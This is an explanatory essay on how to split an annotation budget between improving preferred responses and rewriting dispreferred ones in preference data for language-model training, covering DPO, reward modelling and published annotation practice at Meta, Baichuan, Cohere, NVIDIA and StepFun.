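# Dividing an annotation budget between improving preferred responses and rewriting dispreferred ones

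## What is a preference pair, and what can an annotator change in it?

A preference pair is a unit of training data for language models. It consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response is better. The better one is the preferred response and the other is the dispreferred response, though many papers use the terms "chosen" and "rejected". After pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers use these pairs to train the model to give answers closer to what people want. Datasets range from a few thousand pairs to many millions.

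The label usually comes from an annotator, a person who compares the two responses, though a second language model can also provide it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, annotators picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Training code generally keeps the direction of the choice and discards its strength.

The label is also relative, so it doesn't by itself indicate how good the preferred response is. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses in a pair may be right, or both may be wrong. Relative labels are attractive to collect because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

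### From pairs to a reward model

The idea predates chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one, and the researchers fitted a reward function to their choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to GPT-3 in three steps.

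The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Hired labelers wrote example answers, called demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. Next, labelers ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

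The link between that number and the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. The higher-reward response has a 73% chance if the rewards differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2, and 98% if they differ by 4. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, dispreferred)).

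The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both leaves the probability unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, shifting the rewards so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average.

The formula also predicts that close pairs produce unreliable labels, and there is some evidence that they do. Labelers on the 2022 InstructGPT project agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators judged 75 pairs a second time and chose the same response in 68% of them. They repeated their choice in 73.9% of the pairs they had first rated "much better" but only 58.6% of those rated "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but the difference is in the expected direction. This is a first reason to want a wide gap between the two responses,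 since fewer labels then favor the worse one.

In the last step, the model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

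### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from the RLHF objective, which is to maximize the reward r minus β times the distance from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model before preference training. In the exact solution, each response's probability is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and divided by a normalizing constant Z(x), which makes the probabilities sum to one.

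Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But one can turn the solution around and write the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The awkward constant depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences. It cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

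$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

In this expression, y_w is the preferred response and y_l the dispreferred one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y, π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for the same text, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset. The log-ratio h(y), a difference of logarithms, measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives its usual range as 0.03 to 0.1.

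The gradient shows what one training step does to each response:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where r̂ is β times the log-ratio from the loss. The bracket on the right contains a push to make the preferred response more probable and a push to make the dispreferred response less probable. The factor in front is a weight. It approaches 1 when the model has the pair in the wrong order and 0 when it already has them in the right order by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

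On the first step, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a weight of one half, no matter how much better the annotator thought the preferred response was. Quality scores never enter the loss, so an annotator who widens the quality gap can affect DPO only through the words of the responses.

Nor does the loss guarantee that the preferred response gains probability. Suppose its log-probability falls by 1 while that of the dispreferred response falls by 5. The difference has grown by 4, and the loss goes down. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, distinguish three outcomes that all satisfy DPO:

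- the preferred response rises and the dispreferred one falls;
- both rise, the preferred one by more;
- both fall, the preferred one by less.

The fall in the preferred response's likelihood is called likelihood displacement. Lambert's *Lecture 6* illustrates it with a DPO run on the one-billion-parameter model Olmo, and *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the dispreferred response, which can dominate the loss. The dispreferred response therefore has a real influence on training, even though nobody wants the model to write it.

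DPO spread quickly because it is simple. Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and the Tülu models all used it or a variant. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning performs slightly better in several comparisons, but DPO remains a convenient way to compare datasets.

The origin of the responses also matters. A response is on-policy if the model in training produced it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as another model, a person or an old dataset. Practitioners often loosely count responses from an earlier version of the same model as on-policy. Rafailov and colleagues' standard recipe samples both responses from the reference model. By the strict definition, even an annotator's light edit makes a response off-policy, because the model did not sample the final wording.

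### What an annotator can do with the next few minutes

An annotator shown a prompt and two responses can simply label the pair. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built training data for reward models, each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Harder material takes longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed about 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, and 455 seconds to choose and also mark the passages they liked and disliked. They evidently spent most of that time reading, and marking passages added considerably more information in 36 extra seconds. Rewriting a passage takes much more work than marking it, though.

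An annotator can improve the preferred response by correcting an error or adding a missing step, which shows the model a better answer than it had produced. Alternatively, the annotator can rewrite the dispreferred response.

An annotator can also aim to widen the preference gap itself, meaning the difference in quality between the two responses as measured by a stated scorer. Either edit can widen the gap, but so can sampling more responses and pairing the best with the worst, which requires no editing. Much of the research takes this second approach. Pan and colleagues list rewriting by annotators among the common techniques for building preference data, but they took five existing responses to each prompt, had a reward model sort them into quality tiers, and assembled pairs from the tiers. Experiments like theirs provide the comparison between responses of different quality that a budget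 decision needs, but nobody produced the better responses by correcting the worse ones.

### Three ways to rewrite the dispreferred response

"Rewriting the dispreferred response" can refer to operations with quite different effects. A language model did the rewriting in the examples below, but a person could follow the same instructions.

One way to change a response is to make it worse. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), a project on the safety of models that handle images and text, started with good responses and had Gemini 3.0 Pro damage them. Each response was given one of five error types at random, such as leaving out an essential tool call or breaking the logic between consecutive steps. This produced 3,000 damaged responses, which seeded a set of 18,654 pairs.

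Another is to turn the dispreferred response into a near miss, an answer that is almost right, so that the model has only the error to learn from. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) prompted GPT-4o for a "marginally wrong" output with one of twelve faults, which ranged from factual inaccuracy to bad spelling. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained a model to extract information from pairs of narratives. Where it had no suitable wrong answer from a weaker model, it changed the correct answer as little as possible, kept its structure, and took the false items from the same two narratives. It also limited differences in size so that the model could not tell good answers from bad ones by length alone.

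The remaining operation is repair, which means revising the dispreferred response to create a new preferred one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had GPT-4 Turbo revise them lightly, and used each revision as the preferred response and the original as the dispreferred one. In one example, the model had counted two Paris restaurants in a table that listed three. The revision corrected the count and improved some of the wording but largely followed the original outline.

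Repair is more like improving the preferred response than making the dispreferred one worse, because it adds a new best answer to the data. Annotators told only to "rewrite the worse response" could do any of the three.

### The same gap with a different best answer

Suppose a scorer gives the two responses 6 and 4 out of 10. The table shows how each choice changes the pair, using illustrative figures.

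| What the annotator does | Resulting pair | Gap | Best answer in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels it as it stands | 6 and 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Improves the preferred response | 8 and 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Makes the dispreferred response worse | 6 and 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Turns the dispreferred response into a near miss | 6 and 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Repairs the dispreferred response and keeps the original | 8 and 4 | 4 | 8 |

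An annotator who wants a gap of 4 can raise the preferred response's score from 6 to 8 or lower the dispreferred response's score from 4 to 2. If the scores are treated as Bradley-Terry rewards, the preferred response has a 98% chance of winning the comparison either way. But DPO pushes the model toward a response that scores 8 in the first case and 6 in the second.

How much this matters depends on how good the model already is. A model that typically writes answers scoring 5 can gain from either pair, but one that typically writes answers scoring 7 may get worse if training makes the 6 more probable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues make this argument with a pair scored 8 and 6 and a model that already performs at 9. The concern is realistic, since they estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset.

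Pan and colleagues ran something close to the 6-and-4 comparison, but they selected responses instead of editing them. They built two datasets with almost the same average gap, about 3.5 points on their reward model's scale. The preferred responses averaged −2.98 in one dataset and −5.15 in the other (higher is better, and the scale has no natural zero). They then trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on each and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark of general conversation that corrects for response length. The model scored 33.0 with the better preferred responses and 24.3 with the worse ones. Because the gap was almost the same, the dispreferred responses were also better in the first dataset, so the result does not isolate the effect of the preferred responses. It does show that two datasets with almost the same gap can produce models with very different scores.

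Lowering the 4 to 2 can still be worthwhile. It may be quicker than raising the 6 to 8, particularly when only the good answer takes expertise to write, and the wider gap makes the pair easier to label correctly. The team building the dataset has to weigh these savings against what the model learns from each edit. Its time and money are limited, so to get the best model it has to decide how much to spend on improving preferred responses, rewriting dispreferred ones and labelling new pairs.

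## Where do annotators already rewrite responses?

Annotators have rewritten model responses while collecting preference data since at least 2022, when Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model, chose between two replies at each turn, and could edit one of them. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what the developers of six model families had published about human feedback and found an editing option in two of them, Anthropic's early work and Meta's Llama 3. Baichuan, Cohere and ByteDance, which the survey did not cover, have described similar steps in their technical reports.

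### Llama 3: rank the responses, then edit the better one

Meta released Llama 3 in 2024 and published an unusually detailed account of its annotation process. The process ran in six rounds, each drawing on newer models than the last. For each prompt in a conversation, the steps were as follows:

1. Meta sampled two responses from two different models. The models had different training data or methods, so their strengths differed.
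2. The annotator chose the better response and rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" than the other.
3. Meta encouraged the annotator to improve the preferred response, either by editing the text or by giving the model feedback and having it revise its own answer.

When an annotator edited the preferred response, Meta had three responses ranked from best to worst: the edited one, the original preferred one and the dispreferred one. Each edit therefore added two pairs to the one from the original label. The edited response beats the dispreferred one by a larger margin than it beats the original. In the earlier example of responses scoring 6 and 4, an edit scoring 8 beats the dispreferred response by 4 points and the original by 2. To train the reward model, Meta put each prompt in a single row with all its responses in random order, which made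 training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

Meta trained only on pairs in which annotators had marked one response "significantly better" or "better" than the other, and discarded pairs with similar responses. It trained the reward model on data from every round, but for DPO it used only the latest batches, whose responses came from models close to the one being trained.

About 82% of the comparisons were in general English. Coding made up 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%. The average response was 284 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and the average coding response was 463 tokens. Most of the responses an annotator might edit were therefore a few paragraphs of ordinary prose.

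Meta changed the annotation process for harder material, such as teaching Llama 3 to use a search engine and other tools. Annotators compared two messages at a time and edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message, so editing also kept a bad step from affecting later ones. Annotators had less to correct because Meta had first trained the model on synthetic examples of tool use.

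Meta let annotators correct inaccuracies in the preferred response to questions about images, but kept this step optional because it saw a trade-off between the volume of data and its quality. It also built a small dataset in which people or its best models had rewritten and checked every example. Training on this dataset with DPO improved results in human evaluations, though it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the human rewriters and how much from the models.

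### When is a response worth editing?

A developer that doesn't want to pay to edit every pair needs a rule for choosing which responses to edit. In *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Baichuan asked annotators to modify an answer only when the best available response fell short of a set standard.

Before annotators saw anything, the team sampled five responses to each prompt from its three best models, removed near-duplicates, and had a language model score the rest. It dropped prompts whose responses all scored highly or scored about the same. For some maths and reasoning problems with known answers, it used the automatic scores instead of annotators.

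Annotators ranked the remaining responses, scored each one for helpfulness, fluency and safety, and highlighted any errors. If every response to a prompt scored poorly, the team sent the prompt for modification and added the corrected answer to both the SFT data and the preference data. This rule requires scores because a ranking alone wouldn't show that every response was poor.

Lin and colleagues found that showing annotators a language model's critique made their corrections faster and better. In some cases, people only listed the typical faults in a sample of responses, and a model then searched the rest for those faults and rewrote the responses that had them. The team thought annotators couldn't realistically keep producing good answers for tasks that needed expertise or creativity, so it collected good writing from public sources and had a model write a prompt that each text could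 answer.

*Command A* (2025) describes a different rule, which Cohere used for its enterprise language model of the same name. Annotators rated two responses to the same prompt. If one response was rated higher but still below the top rating, the annotator improved it. Cohere used the rewritten responses for SFT and added them to the preference pairs it used to train both the reward model and Command A.

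Under the two rules, annotators edit responses to different prompts. Suppose both responses score 2 out of 5. Cohere's annotators would leave the tie alone, so the prompt would produce no preference pair. Baichuan's would correct an answer because neither is good enough. If the responses instead score 4 and 2, and the 4 meets Baichuan's standard, Cohere's annotators would improve the 4 and Baichuan's would move on. Cohere's annotators therefore spend more of their editing time improving decent answers, while Baichuan's spend theirs on prompts where the models produced no decent answer. A company's choice of rule is only weak evidence that the rule works better, since the company may have chosen it to suit its staff or software.

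### HelpSteer3: one group gives feedback, another edits

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) assigned feedback and editing to separate groups of annotators. For each response, three to five annotators each wrote two to ten sentences of feedback, starting with a verdict from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The team kept the three pieces of feedback that agreed most, because outliers tended to be mistaken. It then gave them to the second group, who edited the response and summarized their changes.

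The editors worked on responses of middling quality. The team excluded responses that most annotators had called perfectly helpful, since nobody could improve them much, and those that most had called not helpful, since an editor would have had to start again. Baichuan's rule is nearly the opposite, since it treats the worst cases as most in need of a person. The team also selected responses by their own quality rather than by whether they beat the other response in the pair, so the editors may have repaired some dispreferred responses.

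The finished dataset has feedback on 81,642 responses and edited versions of 14,461. Editing lengthened the average response from 1,643 to 1,813 characters. Coding answers accounted for all of the net increase. Editors added an average of 782 characters to them, probably to comment the code, explain it and handle unusual cases.

Many of the early edits were poor. Editors often ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing, so the team had the work redone. For 3,274 original responses, the team then paired the good edit with the bad edit, and also with the unchanged original, and used these pairs to train a reward model to recognize good editing. It included the unchanged originals because a model trained only to imitate the human edits returned about 30% of drafts unchanged. Human editors keep most of the original text, so a model can get most of the words right by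 copying it.

NVIDIA used the data to train a feedback model and an edit model, which revise a chatbot's draft before the user sees it. On Arena Hard, an automatic benchmark of difficult prompts, these revisions raised the score of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 62.4 to 74.8. The score of a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, rose only from 85.0 to 87.0, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals.

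The team then had the stronger model write several drafts, revised each one using more feedback, and kept the best result. This scored 91.0, or 92.7 with a better method of choosing the best result. Picking the best of 16 unedited drafts had already scored 88.5 with a similar amount of generated text, so much of the gain came from choosing among drafts. In a small test, annotators preferred the revised answer for 16 prompts and the original for 7, and rated them about the same for 21.

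Wang and colleagues also used the human edits indirectly, by running the full system on about 22,000 prompts and training other models on its answers. After this training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 88.8 on Arena Hard without any revision step. An annotation budget goes further this way, since the team pays for a fixed number of edits and a model can then make as many more as needed.

### Does human rewriting persist?

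Much training data now involves no human judgement. Developers can use language models as labelers, or have software compare a maths answer with the known solution or run a program against tests. Cohere used such methods widely in 2025 but still paid people to rewrite responses.

Annotators' work at Cohere varied by subject. In maths, Cohere found that synthetic data worked better than human-written data. In code, new synthetic examples helped small models but made almost no difference to large ones, which needed human annotation and varied versions of existing examples. For difficult multilingual tasks, such as using tools or reasoning over long documents, annotators either wrote answers themselves or corrected model outputs until they were acceptable, which is called post-editing. Post-editing gave Cohere more data for the same effort.

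Cohere also found that models could match or beat the human-written reference answers in many multilingual datasets. Rewriting only helps if the annotator can improve on what the model wrote. Models have become much stronger since early 2025, so non-specialists can probably improve fewer of their answers now.

For the image-and-text model described in *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance had annotators rank several responses to general questions, starting from an order suggested by a reward model, and mark the faults in each. They also selected the response that would need the least editing to correct or improve. ByteDance wanted this step to make up for a lack of variety among the sampled responses, which implies that the corrected version joined the dataset, though ByteDance did not say so explicitly. For its SFT data, people corrected errors in model-written answers, which ByteDance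 found much more efficient than having them write answers from scratch.

Other projects spend human time on selection. For the speech model in *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (2025), annotators rated 20 responses to each prompt on a five-point scale, and the developers kept only pairs more than three points apart. If the ratings were whole numbers from 1 to 5, every pair they kept had a 5 and a 1. Having many candidates let the developers find these contrasts without editing responses, and annotators can't easily edit a recording anyway.

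Two research projects also had people judge responses. In *DreamRealm* (2026), which studied models that describe things absent from an image, annotators checked whether the image supported a proposed response. They checked 500 an hour and discarded any response they were unsure about instead of fixing it. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators read two long reports in full, compared them side by side, chose one and wrote down the main reason. These projects show that selection is common in recent research, but they are a poor guide to what the largest developers do.

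### What developers do not disclose

The largest developers publish less than they used to. Chalkidis graded each model family's documentation on ten questions, from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account). Only GPT, Claude and Llama had good early documentation, and for all three it became much less informative with later models. Meta said little more about Llama 4's data than that it combined human-generated data from vendors with synthetic data. Google reported collecting preference pairs from human raters for Gemma but didn't explain how. Chalkidis found no account of how OpenAI used human feedback for GPT-5, if it used any.

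Anthropic said that its contractors for Claude 3 selected preferred outputs, evaluated outputs against various criteria, and probed for safety problems. This list does not include editing, but it may be incomplete. The survey ended in September 2025, so it does not cover what developers have done or disclosed since.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) noted in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, even though they had the strongest models. This does not show whether the specialists were ranking, writing or editing responses. NVIDIA did not always ask for edits. For this companion dataset, it reused the HelpSteer3 prompts and responses and collected 40,476 comparisons, each with short written justifications but no rewriting.

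Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the silence, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention towards reasoning and other new abilities, and the replacement of human feedback by AI feedback. Rewriting may be widespread if companies are keeping quiet for commercial reasons, but rare if AI feedback has taken over.

Even the detailed accounts leave out much of the information needed to set a budget. Meta published the share of comparisons in each subject but not the total number, and wrote only that "a portion" had an edited response. Outsiders can't work out how much of Meta's annotation budget went to editing, or how many additional labels the same money would have bought.

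### Who rewrites the worse response?

Baichuan, Cohere and Llama 3's main process direct annotators' edits to the better response of a ranked pair. Other instructions were looser. Anthropic's crowdworkers could edit one of the two replies, Llama 3's tool annotators could edit either of two flawed messages, and HelpSteer3's editors worked on any response of middling quality. In Llama 3's tool data and in HelpSteer3, the aim was still to improve the response. None of these projects paid people to make a dispreferred response worse or to turn it into a near miss.

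HelpSteer3's bad edits come closest to having annotators deliberately write dispreferred responses. NVIDIA paid people to improve responses and used the poor edits as dispreferred responses. In Anthropic's 2022 safety work, crowdworkers deliberately tried to provoke harmful replies and then picked the more harmful of two, but the model wrote the replies.

Developers usually generate damaged responses automatically. For Llama 3's image data, Meta used a language model to insert subtle errors into good answers, such as a wrong object or a calculation mistake, and used the results as dispreferred responses. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) automatically improved weak tutoring responses and degraded good ones to help build a synthetic training set of 11,346 pairs. ByteDance avoided deliberate errors because it believed reward models learn to detect traces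 of editing instead of differences in quality.

Cost probably explains much of the asymmetry. The search for good responses also produces dispreferred ones at almost no extra cost, so there is less reason to pay people to write them. For Llama 3, Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 responses to a prompt and kept the best as training examples, and in its image work it reused rejected responses as the dispreferred ones. An improved response also has more uses. Cohere could train on the same rewrite as an SFT demonstration and as the preferred half of a pair, while a response made worse on purpose is useful only for comparison.

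## What does rewriting cost compared with ranking, and what does it return?

Editing a response usually takes longer than ranking a few, but it can produce a better answer than any the model sampled. Whether that is worth paying for depends on how much longer editing takes. In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed three annotators as they ranked responses, edited them by hand, and edited them with a faster method of the team's own design.

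### Ranking and editing on the same 21 prompts

The annotators worked full time for the Chinese company StepFun. Their task was to obtain descriptions of images that were good enough for SFT, starting from drafts by the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They used three methods:

- ranking, in which they put four drafts in order and recorded whether the best one was acceptable;
- post-editing, in which they corrected one draft by hand until it was acceptable;
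- token-level correction, in which they replaced the earliest wrong token (a word or piece of a word) and had the model rewrite everything after it, repeating this until the answer was acceptable.

The team split the 21 prompts into three groups of seven. Each annotator used a different method on each group, and the assignments rotated so that every group went through all three methods. This design, called a Latin square, stops a quick annotator or an easy group of prompts from favouring one method. No annotator worked on the same prompt twice, so nobody could save time by remembering it.

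| | Ranking | Post-editing | Token-level correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 336 s | 681 s | 330 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 684 s | 711 s | 516 s |
| Prompts with an acceptable answer | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Preference pairs per prompt | 6 | 0.95 | 7.43 |
| Win rate against the other two methods | 28.6% | 54.8% | 66.7% |
| Workload reported by annotators (0 to 10) | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

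Post-editing takes twice as long as ranking by the median, but only about 4% longer by the mean. An annotator can rank four drafts for a typical prompt in under six minutes. On a hard prompt, the annotator has to read four long, flawed drafts and weigh their faults against each other, and a few such prompts raised the mean ranking time to twice the median. Post-editing involves only one draft, and its mean and median times are close.

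An employer pays for the hard prompts too, so the mean is the better guide to cost. Over all 21 prompts, ranking took about 4.0 hours, post-editing 4.1 and token-level correction 3.0. But two or three very slow prompts can shift the mean in a sample this small, so the gap between methods might be quite different in another trial.

Ranking also produced an acceptable answer for only 11 of the 21 prompts. Counting the time spent on all 21, ranking took nearly 22 minutes per acceptable answer, compared with 12 for post-editing and under 9 for token-level correction. The two editing methods produced an acceptable answer for every prompt by design, since annotators kept editing until the answer was good enough.

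Post-editing looks much worse than ranking to a team that wants only preference pairs. It yields one pair per prompt, the draft and its corrected version, or none if the draft was already acceptable, which happened once. Ranking four drafts yields six pairs, although they overlap and so carry less information than six separate judgements.

The win rates come from GPT-5.5, which compared each pair of final answers in both orders. People preferred answers edited by token-level correction to post-edited ones in 54.8% of comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from an even split with so few prompts. The safest reading is that the two methods produced answers of similar quality and that both beat the best of four drafts.

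The study compares software as well as methods, because annotators used a different program for each method. They ranked drafts in Argilla, post-edited them in POTATO, and made token-level corrections in onPanda, StepFun's own tool. A clumsy editing screen would make post-editing look slower than it is. The annotators had not helped to build onPanda, but they worked for StepFun.

### Correcting one word and letting the model continue

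onPanda colours each token of a response by the probability the model gave it. At the first mistake, the annotator opens a list of up to 20 alternatives from the model and clicks on a better one, or types a replacement if none fits. The program deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the corrected text. In one example, an annotator clicked to change "triangles" to "shapes", let the model continue, and then typed "trapezoid" where the model had begun to write another shape.

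Token-level correction saves time partly because models repeat their mistakes. A post-editor has to find every mention of an object that isn't in the image. With token-level correction, fixing the first mention is often enough, because the model then writes a continuation consistent with the fix. The program also saves each abandoned version and pairs it with the final answer, so one prompt yields more than seven pairs. One annotator said that ranking, by contrast, meant holding a very long context in mind.

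StepFun has used the tool for 25,596 annotation sessions on images, 105,143 on audio and 1,257 on agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps). These sessions produced about 388,000 corrections. In the accepted answers, the model generated 97.0% of the tokens, and annotators picked 2.1% from the list of alternatives and typed the remaining 0.9%.

The median image session lasted 1.65 minutes, far less than the 5.5 minutes in the controlled study. About half of the accepted image answers needed no correction. StepFun recorded 3,557 hours of work on images, an average of about 8 minutes per session. That is five times the median, which again suggests that a small number of cases were very slow. The same calculation for agent sessions gives an average of 25 minutes, below their median of 31, so the total hours and the session times may not measure quite the same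 thing.

The method depends on the model being mostly right, because if nearly every sentence contains an error, the annotator has to intervene so often that the savings disappear. Annotators also disagree about where the first error is. When four people independently corrected the same 21 drafts, any two chose exactly the same place 31% of the time. That is far above the 0.2% expected by chance, but another annotator would still often have produced different pairs.

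Finding the error still seems to need a person. Yang and colleagues asked nine recent models to do the annotators' job. GPT-6 was the best at locating errors, and it chose the same place as the annotator in 24% of flawed answers. That score probably understates its ability, since people often disagree too. A more serious problem is that GPT-6 left only 17% of the acceptable answers alone.

The team's results show that token-level correction can produce acceptable answers quickly. It did not train a model on any of this data, so the results do not show that those answers or pairs lead to a better model.

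### Marking faults and leaving the rewriting to the model

Sky CH-Wang and colleagues did train models in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Their annotators compared two long responses, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked boxes to explain why, but did no rewriting. This annotation took only 9% longer than choosing the better response (455 seconds against 419).

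Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had written the responses, then revised them using the feedback. It addressed one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, so a response with five complaints went through five revisions. The dataset contains 277 of these chains, with 1,303 steps in total. The team trained the same model on different kinds of pairs taken from this material:

- ranked pairs, made of two original responses in the order the annotator preferred;
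- first edits, made of the original response and the version with one passage fixed;
- full rewrites, made of the original and the final version;
- stepwise edits, made of each version in the chain and the next.

Four people then compared the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts, and a GPT-4 judge compared answers to 138. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The brackets show the 95% interval for each model's difference from the best one.

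| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | none | 1383 (−305 to −71) | 1355 (−314 to −223) |
| SFT on the final versions only | none | 1377 (−310 to −70) | 1353 (−313 to −234) |
| Ranked pairs | 277 | 1465 (−247 to −4) | 1376 (−291 to −207) |
| First edits | 277 | 1525 (−183 to +52) | 1435 (−232 to −147) |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 (−155 to +52) | 1617 (−57 to +31) |
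| Stepwise edits, random subset | 277 | 1620 (−120 to +105) | 1602 (−76 to +28) |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 (best) | 1629 (best) |

The ratings imply that people would prefer the model trained on all the stepwise edits to the one trained on ranked pairs about 73% of the time. With only 263 human comparisons, though, the interval for the rating difference comes within 4 points of zero. GPT-4 found a much clearer gap across 2,898 comparisons. Neither the human judges nor GPT-4 could reliably separate full rewrites from stepwise edits.

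The extra pairs added little. Training on all 1,303 stepwise edits instead of 277 raised the human rating by 14 points and the GPT-4 rating by 27, both well within the margin of error. CH-Wang and colleagues calculated that one 455-second session yields about 10.4 pairs on average, compared with one from ranking, which makes their method more than nine times faster per pair. Their results suggest this overstates the benefit, since most of the gain came without the extra pairs. The 7.43 pairs per prompt from onPanda may overstate the benefit in the same way, because many of them also come from successive versions of one answer.

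Another weakness of the comparison with ranked pairs is that all the edit-based runs started from the model already trained with SFT on the final versions, while the ranked-pair run started from the original model. SFT alone didn't improve the model, which got a human rating of 1377 against 1383 for the original. But it may have made the later preference training more effective, for example by making the rewritten answers more probable. A run on ranked pairs starting from the SFT model would have settled this.

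Most of the advantage of full rewrites over ranked pairs probably comes from the rewrites themselves rather than the starting model. First edits began from the same SFT model as full rewrites, yet the GPT-4 judge rated them 182 points lower.

The training loss also differed, because the team tried several for each kind of pair and kept whichever did best on separate validation data. They chose ordinary DPO for ranked pairs and a variant called APO-down for all the edits, partly because DPO could break down on stepwise edits. This fairly compares the best available training method for each kind of data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

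Even with these reservations, the result supports having annotators spend a little more time marking faults and having the model do the rewriting, which is the slow part.

### How long does editing take on other kinds of text?

Editing takes longer relative to ranking when the texts are short. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), experienced annotators took 61.5 seconds to compare two summaries of about 30 tokens each and 195.5 seconds, more than three times as long, to write an ideal summary themselves. Writing a criticism took 182.5 seconds, only 13 seconds less than writing the summary. The annotators in the Llama experiment probably worked faster partly because they could tick boxes.

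For longer texts, rewriting can cost the same as ranking. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave the same group of workers two tasks: ranking four answers to a question, and marking every error in one answer and writing a corrected version. Each task took about 6 minutes and cost $1.65. Writing an answer to the same kind of question from scratch had taken about 15 minutes in an earlier project. At StepFun, correcting one draft also took about as long, on average, as ranking four.

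Marking errors still takes much less time than correcting them. In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten people marked or corrected machine translations of English talks into German. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its wrong words. Some of that time went on needless changes. Annotators left 26% of sentences unmarked when asked to mark errors, but only 0.3% unchanged when asked to correct them.

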